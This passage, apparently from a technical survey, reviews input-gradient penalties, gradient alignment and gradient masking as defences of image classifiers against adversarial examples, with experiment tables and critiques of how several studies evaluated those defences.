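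The argument extends to deep ReLU networks by counting paths. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU on it is active. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assume that the weights are independent with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, and that each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights. When the sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the cross terms between different paths average to zero. Each path's squared term keeps a factor of 2/n × ½ = 1/n for every unit on the path.

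In a fully connected network with d input pixels and hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units, the square of each path's contribution to the derivative therefore averages 1/(d n₁n₂). Since n₁n₂ paths lead from a pixel to a logit, the squared derivative averages 1/d, regardless of the sizes of the hidden layers. The same holds for deeper networks and, apart from effects at the image edges, for convolutional ones. The ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient is therefore about 1 for any input size, while its ℓ1 norm grows like √d.

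If ε grows with the input dimension d so that each pixel can change by a fixed amount, the damage from ℓ2 attacks grows at the same rate as the damage from ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 norm of the gradient does not grow with d, but changing each pixel by a fixed amount gives a perturbation whose ℓ2 length grows like √d.

The proof applies to networks before training and does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Smaller initial weights would shrink the gradients, but in a deep network they would also make the signal fade until training became impossible. Average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, should also reduce the gradient. In an experiment with 20 networks per design, pooled networks were more robust than those without pooling, but by less than the theory predicts.

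To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The larger images contain no new information, so any change in vulnerability had to come from the networks. At each size, they trained networks with the same number of parameters, using PGD training of various strengths. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, as the theory for untrained networks predicts, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger PGD training reduced the growth and eventually stopped it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

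They repeated the experiment with about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes, this time shrinking the images from 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability again grew with image size. But PGD training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. A suitably trained network can therefore use the extra detail, and high resolution is not harmful in itself.

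### Small gradients on training images, larger ones on test images

After about 50 passes through the data, the average gradient norm of these networks kept falling on training images and stopped depending on image size, even without regularisation. On test images, it rose and still grew like √d. PGD training did not remove this gap between training and test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to the large gradients they had before training when they are evaluated away from the training points.

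Part of the gap may come from the error factor in ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y). Late in training, a network fits nearly all its training images, so p − y is close to zero for them even if the Jacobian is large. The network still misclassifies some test images, often confidently, and p − y is large for those. Consistent with this explanation, the test loss of the less regularised networks rose later in training while the share of misclassified test images continued to fall. Stopping when the test loss was lowest reduced accuracy somewhat but gave much less vulnerable networks. Hoffman and colleagues' penalty on the logit Jacobian, which does not contain the error factor, had reduced the Jacobian on test images as well.

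On the largest images, the first-order formula predicted only about half of the actual rise in test loss for trained networks. The actual rise divided by ε, which is the average slope between an image and its attacked version, was about twice the gradient norm at the original image. Gradient size still ranked the networks well by vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues think this underestimate might explain why training with repeated steps, as in PGD, works better in practice than training with single-step attacks.

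### Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments

The 2016 paper that introduced defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened predictions, also mentioned double backpropagation as a possible defence. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation on MNIST, on a greyscale version of the Street View House Numbers (SVHN), and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. On each data set they trained the same small convolutional network in four ways: without a defence, with defensive distillation, with adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, and with double backpropagation.

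Besides FGSM, they used two attacks meant to make the network predict a particular wrong class. The targeted gradient sign method (TGSM) moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class, either once or repeatedly. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) leaves most of the image unchanged. It alters one or two pixels at a time, choosing those that most raise the target class's probability and lower the probabilities of the other classes.

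Ross and Doshi-Velez generated FGSM and TGSM examples from each of the four networks and tested them on all four, covering both white-box and transferred attacks. On all three data sets, the network trained with double backpropagation was very robust to FGSM examples made for the other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in that training, but double backpropagation generally did better at larger ε. The two methods seemed to protect against different examples, and on SVHN, a network trained with both was the most robust to white-box attacks and to examples from an undefended network.

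However, white-box attacks on the network with double backpropagation succeeded, and the resulting examples fooled the other three networks about equally well, even the one with both defences. This undermines the good results on transferred attacks, because an attacker who cannot see the target can still choose the substitute model. Training the substitute with double backpropagation would have defeated every defence in the experiment. The choice of λ also favoured the method's results on transferred attacks, because Ross and Doshi-Velez picked the value with the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM examples among those that kept clean accuracy at 97% or more of its normal level.

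They did not report accuracy for JSMA and repeated TGSM, because many of the examples made for the gradient-regularised network looked like the target class. If an attack turns a 0 into something people read as a 6, the answer "6" is hardly wrong. They therefore showed 11 people 30 attacked images each, all of which had fooled the network concerned, and asked for the most and second most plausible digits. The participants did not know the original labels.

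| Data and judgement | Undefended (%) | Distilled (%) | Gradient-regularised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: people chose the target | 2.0 | 0.0 | 16.4 |
| MNIST: mistake "reasonable" | 26.0 | 23.5 | 41.8 |
| SVHN: people chose the target | 40.0 | 1.7 | 46.3 |
| SVHN: mistake "reasonable" | 63.3 | 25.4 | 81.5 |

On MNIST, participants judged the attacker's target to be the most plausible digit in 16.4% of the adversarial examples for the gradient-regularised network and 2.0% of those for the undefended one. They commented that many of the examples for the gradient-regularised network were fairly convincing, and thought that spurious noise was enough to fool the other two networks.

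The samples are small. The 330 judgements cover six combinations of network and data set, or about 55 each, so 16.4% against 2.0% is roughly nine images against one. A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant gave the target as either answer or could not recognise any digit, so an attack that merely ruined the image also produced "reasonable" mistakes. For the difference in unreasonable mistakes between the undefended and gradient-regularised networks, the p-values were 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

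The study also left out adversarial training, and its gradient-regularised networks used a variant of double backpropagation. The variant replaces the true label in the penalty with equal probabilities for all classes, so the error factor does not shrink to zero when the network is confident and correct. In the FGSM tests, networks trained with this variant had been slightly less accurate than those trained with the standard penalty. The study suggests that a gradient penalty can force attackers to make meaningful changes to an image, but on MNIST more than four in five successful attacks still did not convince people.

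### Penalising the logits instead of the loss

In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian, which Sokolić and colleagues had linked to the classification margin. They added the penalty only after ordinary training had finished. On MNIST, this gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than applying the penalty from the start.

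Their main test was DeepFool, an attack that approximates the decision boundaries near an image as flat, moves the image towards the closest one, and repeats this until the network's decision changes. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to change the decision, as a percentage of the length of the image vector.

| Training | MNIST clean accuracy (%) | MNIST perturbation (%) | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 perturbation (%) |
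|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Double backpropagation | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Logit Jacobian | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Logit Jacobian and adversarial training | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 |

The logit penalty gained far more than double backpropagation on both data sets. It also did better under FGSM, though not under JSMA on MNIST. The error factor would lead one to expect this, since the logit penalty still affects training on images the network already classifies well.

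On MNIST, the penalty cut the Jacobian's average norm from 0.14 to 0.03, but the perturbation that DeepFool needed grew by only two thirds. To first order, the distance to the decision boundary is the correct logit's lead divided by the rate at which an attack can reduce that lead. A penalty on the logits tends to shrink the lead too, which probably cancelled much of the benefit of the smaller Jacobian.

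### Attacks that were too weak

FGSM takes one large step in a direction that is correct only at the starting point. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, like PGD without a random start. In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained with Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty against FGSM, BIM and C&W, an iterative attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The C&W attack here raises the logit of a wrong class above that of the correct one. BIM and C&W took ten steps each. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with attack sizes on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST and in brightness levels for CIFAR-10.

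| Data and attack size | Training | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 72.7 | 22.5 | 21.6 |
| | Double backpropagation | 91.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Ordinary | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Double backpropagation | 60.4 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Double backpropagation | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | Ordinary | 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
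| | Double backpropagation | 19.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

On MNIST, double backpropagation does improve robustness to perturbations of size 0.1, though the improvement looks larger under stronger attacks because the ordinary network does so badly against them. At 0.2, FGSM overstates robust accuracy threefold, and at 0.3 no benefit remains. On CIFAR-10, the defence fails against perturbations of 3 brightness levels, slightly more than twice the size at which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found gradient penalties and PGD training equivalent.

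Yu and colleagues compared double backpropagation with their own method, so better tuning might have improved the figures for double backpropagation. Their method penalises the gradient of the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one. It kept 52.6% accuracy under BIM at size 0.2 on MNIST and 50.1% at 3 levels on CIFAR-10. These results again favour penalties without the error factor.

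Removing the error factor did not always make networks robust enough. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalised the ℓ1 norm of each output's gradient and attacked three MNIST networks with white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 50 increased robust accuracy from 22.6% to 45.1% in the best network but only from 3.2% to 6.4% in the worst. They concluded that the penalty alone does not make a model robust, even against this single-step attack.

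In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed that other researchers soon refuted most papers proposing a defence, and blamed the difficulty of testing defences properly. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which applies their advice to a later defence, lists several of the recommended checks: confirming that iterative attacks do more damage than single-step ones, testing random noise of the same size, running at least one attack that uses no gradients, and trying an attack designed for the specific defence.

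By these standards, Lyu and colleagues' Gaussian noise was only a preliminary check. Neither the FGSM results of Goodfellow, Ororbia, Seck and their colleagues nor the FGSM accuracy figures of Ross and Doshi-Velez can establish robustness. Jakubovitz and Giryes used iterative attacks, but DeepFool stops at the first misclassification it finds, so the size of its perturbation is only an upper limit on the smallest that would change the classification. FGSM remains popular because it takes little computation. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses it as the main gradient-based test, though only as part of a broader security score.

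All the white-box attacks in these experiments, including BIM and C&W, follow the target network's gradients. They therefore cannot rule out gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples.

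## Shaping where the gradient points, from 2017

A small input gradient limits how strongly a network responds to its input, but not which parts it responds to. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, therefore penalised the gradient only for input features that a person had marked as irrelevant. They were worried about training data in which a misleading cue predicts the label. For example, one model had learned that asthma lowers the risk for pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma had done well in the training data only because hospitals gave them better care.

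### Marking inputs that should not matter

Each training example gets a mask A, with a 1 for every input value that should not affect the prediction and a 0 for the rest. With K classes and probabilities pₖ, the objective for one example is

L + λ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)²,

plus a little weight decay. A mask of zeros gives ordinary training, and a mask of ones penalises the whole gradient, much as double backpropagation does. Tangent Prop had also penalised selected directions, but the mask selects individual pixels and can differ from image to image. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

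The penalty uses the sum of the log probabilities of all classes, which worked best in practice. The gradient of this sum is Jᵀ(1 − Kp), where J is the Jacobian of the logits, 1 is a vector of ones and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and a confident prediction, the weights in 1 − Kp are close to −9 for the predicted class and 1 for each of the others. Unlike the factor p − y in double backpropagation, these weights do not approach zero when the network is confident and correct.

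The main test was a version of MNIST with a decoy. Every image had a 4-by-4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training set, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the shade alone identified the digit. In the test set, the shade was random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network reached 96% on ordinary MNIST test images. When the mask covered the squares, accuracy on the decoy test set rose to the same level.

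The ten training shades are 25 brightness levels apart, so a network could have satisfied the penalty and still used the square to predict the digit, if its output was flat at each shade and changed only between shades. Accuracy recovered on the test set, where the shades are random, so the trained network did not do this.

A second test combined two unrelated data sets, so that each record held 30 measurements of a tumour and 4 of an iris flower. Without a mask, average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test records. With a mask over the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same whether they were present or not.

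Tuning λ on validation data fails here, because data drawn from the same source contain the same misleading cue. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, recommends raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Only some examples need masks. On a set of tiny coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules, masking about 5% of the examples made the network switch rules, and 50 masked examples were enough when every batch included some of them.

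If nobody knows which cue is misleading, the program can generate the masks itself. It trains a network, masks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second network that has to rely on something else, and repeats. On the decoy digits, the second network already matched the baseline, but some later networks went back to using the squares. The procedure produces several accurate networks, but an expert still has to decide which uses acceptable evidence.

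In both tests of misleading cues, the experimenters had planted the cue and knew which inputs carried it. Ross acknowledges that masks are hard to specify when individual inputs, such as pixels, mean little by themselves. A cue such as the weather in a photograph has no fixed set of pixels to mask.

### Gradients that resemble images

The input gradient of an ordinary image classifier looks like noise when displayed as a picture. In an adversarially trained network, it loosely resembles the image, and changing the image along the gradient of another class adds recognisable features of that class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of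 the input. This suggested that robust classifiers have such gradients however they are trained. Several groups then asked whether training a network to have these gradients would make it robust.

At first sight it should not, because the first-order damage from an attack depends on the gradient's size and not on what it looks like. But direction can matter through the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear unit without a bias, that distance is

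|w · x| / ‖w‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the gradient w and the input x. The length of w cancels, and only its direction remains. The earlier logistic unit, with w = (3, −4) and x = (0.2, 0.1), has |cos θ| = 0.18 and a distance of 0.04. If w pointed along x, the distance would be 0.22.

When the unit has a bias, the distance no longer equals the alignment. Setting the bias to 3 raised the distance to 0.64 without changing the gradient's direction. A more general 2019 theorem by Christian Etmann and three colleagues gives an upper bound on the distance, as estimated from a linear approximation of the network. The bound is the alignment |x · g| / ‖g‖₂ plus a term C/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the gap between the two largest logits. (For the unit with the bias, C = 3 and the bound is exact, since 0.04 + 3/5 = 0.64.) Because this is an upper bound, good alignment allows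 robustness but does not guarantee it.

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) used this theorem to motivate JARN, which borrows its training scheme from GANs. A small adaptor layer converts the classifier's loss gradient into the range of pixel values. A discriminator network is trained to distinguish the converted gradients from real training images, while the classifier and the adaptor are trained to make them harder to distinguish. The classifier's update backpropagates through the discriminator and then through the classifier's own backward pass, so this is double backpropagation with a learned penalty. Chan and colleagues applied JARN only in the last quarter of training, which worked as well as using it throughout.

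The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for attacks that change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The number after PGD is its step count.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 | PGD, 10 | PGD, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double backpropagation | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
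| Adversarial, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |

JARN's robust accuracy roughly halves each time the number of attack steps doubles and is still falling at 20 steps, so its true robust accuracy is probably well below 15.5%. Adversarial training loses almost no accuracy between 10 and 20 steps. JARN also adds random noise to its training images, so it should be compared with the noise row. By that comparison, the image-like gradients add 8 percentage points at 20 steps.

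Chan and colleagues ruled out gradient masking because transferred attacks did less damage than white-box ones. Adversarial examples made on a second JARN network reduced accuracy to 17.4%, close to the white-box figure. This suggests that the white-box attack was working, but not that it had converged. On MNIST, JARN kept 98.1% accuracy under a 40-step attack at ε = 0.3, almost its clean accuracy. A result this good should be checked with an attack that uses no gradients.

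### Choosing a target for the gradient

JARN leaves it to a discriminator to decide what a good gradient looks like. If a trained network already computes the function to be learned, its gradients can serve as exact targets. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, trained a student network m to match both the values and the input gradients of a teacher f, by minimising

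‖f(x) − m(x)‖₂² + ‖∇f(x) − ∇m(x)‖₂².

Matching gradients pushes the student to be exactly as steep as the teacher, rather than flatter. On six of seven standard test functions, it greatly reduced the test error. On the seventh, a very bumpy function, it did worse when there were few training points. Czarnecki and colleagues also compressed networks that played Atari games into smaller ones, matching random projections of the gradients of the log probabilities. These students imitated their teachers more closely than students trained without gradient matching, particularly when they had few recorded game states to learn from.

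An image data set comes without a teacher, so someone has to invent the target gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, gave every class c a target t_c at each training image and trained with

L + λ Σ_c (1 − cos(∇z_c, t_c)),

where z_c is the logit of class c and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine ignores length, so the penalty never asks for a small gradient, and training uses no perturbed images.

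Three kinds of target point from the current image x towards a representative r_c of the class, so that t_c = r_c − x. The representative is one arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all of them, or the nearest one in a limited sample. The fourth kind comes from a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates the gradient of the log density of noisy images. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x),

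so subtracting the generator's estimate without a class from its estimate for class c gives the gradient an ideal classifier should have. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for an 18-layer residual network under AutoAttack, with ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
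| Target: class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

These results are far stronger than JARN's, and the test was stronger too. Raising λ increased both alignment and robustness. The diffusion targets beat adversarial training in two settings where adversarial training does badly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 65.96%, compared with 46.33% for the better adversarially trained network. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it was 61.02%, compared with 42.99%. The diffusion model supplies information that adversarial training doesn't have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

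In the row for one image per class, pointing every gradient for "frog" at the same arbitrary photograph of a frog worked about as well as pointing it at the average frog. Ganz and colleagues conclude that human-looking gradients imply robustness, but this result makes it doubtful that the human-looking part matters. The targets r_c − x all change slowly and predictably as x moves, unlike an ordinary network's gradients, and this steadiness may matter more than any resemblance to an image. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) also found that such resemblance is a poor measure of robustness. As networks became more robust, their gradients grew more image-like up to an intermediate level of robustness, then less so.

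Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tried a much simpler target, the image's edge map, on full-size ImageNet photographs. They chose it because they had noticed that gradients are largest along the edges of objects in robust networks, but in flat regions in ordinary ones. The correlation between log gradient size and log edge strength was about +0.56 in robust networks and −0.45 in an ordinary one. They compute the edge map by filtering the image for horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, squaring both results and adding them. At each step they pick one class at random, favouring those with higher predicted probability, and align the gradient of its logit with the edge map using the same cosine penalty.

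With no penalty on the gradient's size, this gave a Swin transformer 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 0% for ordinary training, 51.58% for the paper's penalty on the gradient's size, and 56.16% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 76.80%, close to the 77.20% of adversarial training. Although the size penalty did better under attack, the edge result is good evidence that direction matters, because AutoAttack is a demanding test and an edge map contains nothing about the object's class.

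Two variants failed. Training the network to align the gradient of the loss, instead of a logit, with the edge map made no progress in 27 passes through the data. Training it to align the absolute values of a logit's gradient with the map did make progress, but the network learned a shortcut. Its gradient was large along the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust.

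### Aligning gradients with features

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) adds Σᵢ βᵢ(1 − cos(∇L, Fᵢ)) to the loss, where Fᵢ is the list of values at layer i, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those values, and βᵢ sets the strength at that layer. It applies this method, called gradient-feature alignment, to the first three layers. At the first layer, this aligns the input gradient with the image itself.

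They argue that a gradient parallel to the image x has no component perpendicular to it, so a perturbation perpendicular to x leaves the loss unchanged to first order. They regard changes parallel to x as mostly harmless because these only rescale the image. An attacker may use any direction, though. The alignment also generalised poorly, with a first-layer cosine of about 0.93 on training images but only 0.54 on test images. At 0.54, the perpendicular component still has 84% of the gradient's length.

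The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network still classified correctly under each attack, counting only images that all the compared networks classified correctly beforehand. APGD is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4 | 53.2 | 77.9 |
| PGD | 8.3 | 24.6 | 74.6 |
| APGD | 0.1 | 42.5 | 57.8 |
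| APGD, targeted | 0.0 | 28.0 | 19.4 |
| Square Attack | 8.1 | 27.9 | 57.3 |
| AutoAttack | 86.3 | 87.5 | 86.5 |

The last row cannot be right if the perturbation size was the same in every row. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails, so the undefended network could not score above 0%. The adversarially trained network also did better against APGD than against PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. The settings probably differed between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

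Targeted APGD lowered DeepDefense's accuracy more than any other attack in the table, and it reverses the ranking. It tries to reach particular wrong classes, using gradients other than the loss gradient that DeepDefense trained. Accuracy fell from 74.6% under PGD to 19.4% under targeted APGD, which suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from loss gradients that pointed attackers in an unhelpful direction. Lin and colleagues' claim to outperform adversarial training rests on the weaker attacks.

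### Same predictions, different logit gradients

Several of these penalties act on the gradient of a logit. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raised a basic objection to interpreting this gradient. Adding any function h of the input to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by the same factor, exp(h(x)), which cancels. The probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient are unchanged, but every logit's gradient changes by ∇h, which can be anything.

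The earlier logistic unit is equivalent to a two-class network with the logits z₁ = 3x₁ and z₂ = 4x₂. At x = (0.2, 0.1) the logits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the probability of class 1 is 0.550. Their gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Suppose a penalty falls to zero as both gradients align with (1, 1). Each gradient's cosine with that direction is 0.71. Adding h(x) = 100(x₁ + x₂) to both logits raises them to 30.6 and 30.4 and changes their gradients to (103, 100) and (100, 104), whose cosines with (1, 1) are above 0.999. The penalty almost vanishes, but the difference between the logits is still 0.2, its gradient is still (3, −4), and the decision boundary is still 0.04 away.

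Most of the penalties use a gradient of the form Jᵀw, where w has one weight per class. The shift changes this gradient by ∇h times the sum of the weights, so the objection affects these penalties unless their weights sum to zero. The table applies this rule with class 1 as the correct class.

| Penalty | Weights | Sum | What the shift can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | p − y | 0 | Nothing |
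| Masked log probabilities | 1 − Kp | 0 | Nothing |
| Size of the logit Jacobian | each class in turn | 1 | Lower it from 25 to 12.5 |
| Size of the true class's logit gradient | y | 1 | Lower it from 9 to 0 |
| Ganz and colleagues | each class in turn | 1 | Improve the alignment |
| Edge alignment | one class | 1 | Make it almost perfect |

JARN and DeepDefense avoid this problem because they use the gradient of the loss, and the Atari version of Sobolev training avoids it because it uses log probabilities. Yu and colleagues' penalty also avoids it, because it applies to the gap between two logits, which have weights of 1 and −1.

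A shift can only partly reduce a penalty on the size of the whole logit Jacobian, because at best it subtracts the average of the logit gradients from each of them. In the example this leaves (1.5, −2) and (−1.5, 2), and the remaining penalty of 12.5 depends only on differences between logits, which do affect predictions. With more classes, a shift usually removes a smaller share of the penalty. For ten logit gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, it would remove a tenth. If the penalty covers only the true class's logit, a shift can remove all of it.

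Among the alignment penalties, the exposure depends on how much the targets for different classes agree. The edge map is the same for every class, so a single function h can satisfy the whole penalty. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can take any chosen values and gradients at finitely many points, so such a function exists for any finite training set. The targets r_c − x share the term −x, which is the gradient of −½‖x‖². If x and r_c are equally long and perpendicular, a large multiple of that function alone would bring every cosine to 0.71. The diffusion targets are the safest because the gradients of log p(c | x), weighted by the class probabilities, add up to zero, so no single direction can agree with all of them. This may partly explain why they gave the best robustness, although a trained diffusion model only approximates these gradients.

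The robust accuracies that Ganz and Rodríguez-Muñoz and their colleagues measured remain valid despite the objection. AutoAttack tests whether predictions change, and a shift leaves every prediction as it was, so a shift cannot raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks must therefore have satisfied the penalties at least partly by changing their predictions. But robustness cannot be inferred from alignment, because a network can have perfectly aligned logit gradients and no robustness.

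The edge experiment suggests that training used the shift to some extent. In the adversarially trained network, logit gradients and loss gradients correlated equally well with the edges, at 0.56 and 0.57. In the edge-aligned network, the correlations were 0.61 for the logit gradients and 0.39 for the loss gradients, which no shift can affect. Ordinary training gives −0.44 for the loss gradients, so most of the change was real, but some of the alignment may lie in a part common to all the logits, which has no influence on the predictions.

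The objection is more damaging for people who use gradients to explain predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it on VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier. After a small change to the network, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while the network's probabilities and the heatmaps based on them stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks that differ in the same way, without any tampering.

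Loss gradients can also change substantially while the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a tiny, rapid wave to the loss. A wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10. Unlike the logit shift, this requires a very uneven function, and a penalty on the gradient's size discourages it.

Logit gradients often look meaningful even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of the images, where z_c is the log density of images of class c, up to a constant. A shift changes this implied density but not the classification. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 to improve or worsen the density, then generated images by following the logit gradients from random starting points. A separately trained classifier recognised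 the intended class in 59.5% of the images from an ordinary network, 72.8% of those from a network with an improved density and 16.4% of those from a network with a worsened one. The best result, 80.1%, came from a plain penalty on the gradient's norm, which had no target direction and lowered clean accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.6%.

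## When a small gradient misleads: masking and curvature, from 2018

An input gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the point where it is computed. For example, a classifier with one input might have the score 1 − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.01), where a positive score means the correct class. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so any penalty on the input gradient of the loss, the probabilities or the score is also zero. But the score starts to fall at x = 0.01 and is negative beyond x = 0.02. An attack that follows the gradient from x = 0 never moves, although adversarial examples lie just over 0.02 away. This effect is called gradient masking, and a defence can cause it by accident.

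### Defensive distillation

The best-known case involves a softmax with a temperature T,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T),

where a higher T makes the probabilities more even. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature and relabelled the training images with its probabilities. They then trained a second network of the same design on the new labels, at the same temperature, and set T back to 1 for use. They had considered double backpropagation and rejected it, because it slows training down and constrains the network only very close to the training examples.

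With T = 100, the success rate of JSMA, the attack that alters a few pixels at a time, fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The input gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues took as a sign that the network had become smoother.

The gradient shrinks because the temperature drops after training. To reach a probability near 1 at T = 100, a network needs logits 100 times as large as at T = 1, and they stay that large when the temperature drops. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the average ℓ1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. At T = 1, logits this large usually make the other classes' probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. But dividing all the logits by the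 same positive number never changes which one is largest, so changing the temperature doesn't move the decision boundary.

For example, multiplying the weights (3, −4) of the earlier logistic unit by 100 raises the score from 0.2 to 20, lowers the probability of the wrong class to 2 × 10⁻⁹ and shrinks the gradient's ℓ2 norm from 2.25 to about 10⁻⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic, p then rounds to exactly 1, so p − y is 0 and FGSM leaves the input unchanged, even though the decision still flips at a distance of 0.04.

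Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, a version of JSMA made the distilled network assign their chosen wrong class to 96.4% of MNIST digits, altering 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network and needed 45 pixels, but they had adapted it to distilled networks.

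Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced the C&W attack, which avoids the softmax by working with differences between logits. It succeeded against distilled networks every time. The average ℓ2 perturbation was larger than for ordinary networks, at 2.2 instead of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The temperature does not seem to be the reason, since its correlation with perturbation size on MNIST was −0.05. Transferred attacks also worked, without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified by a wide margin fooled the distilled network up to 100% of the time. FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and this remained unexplained.

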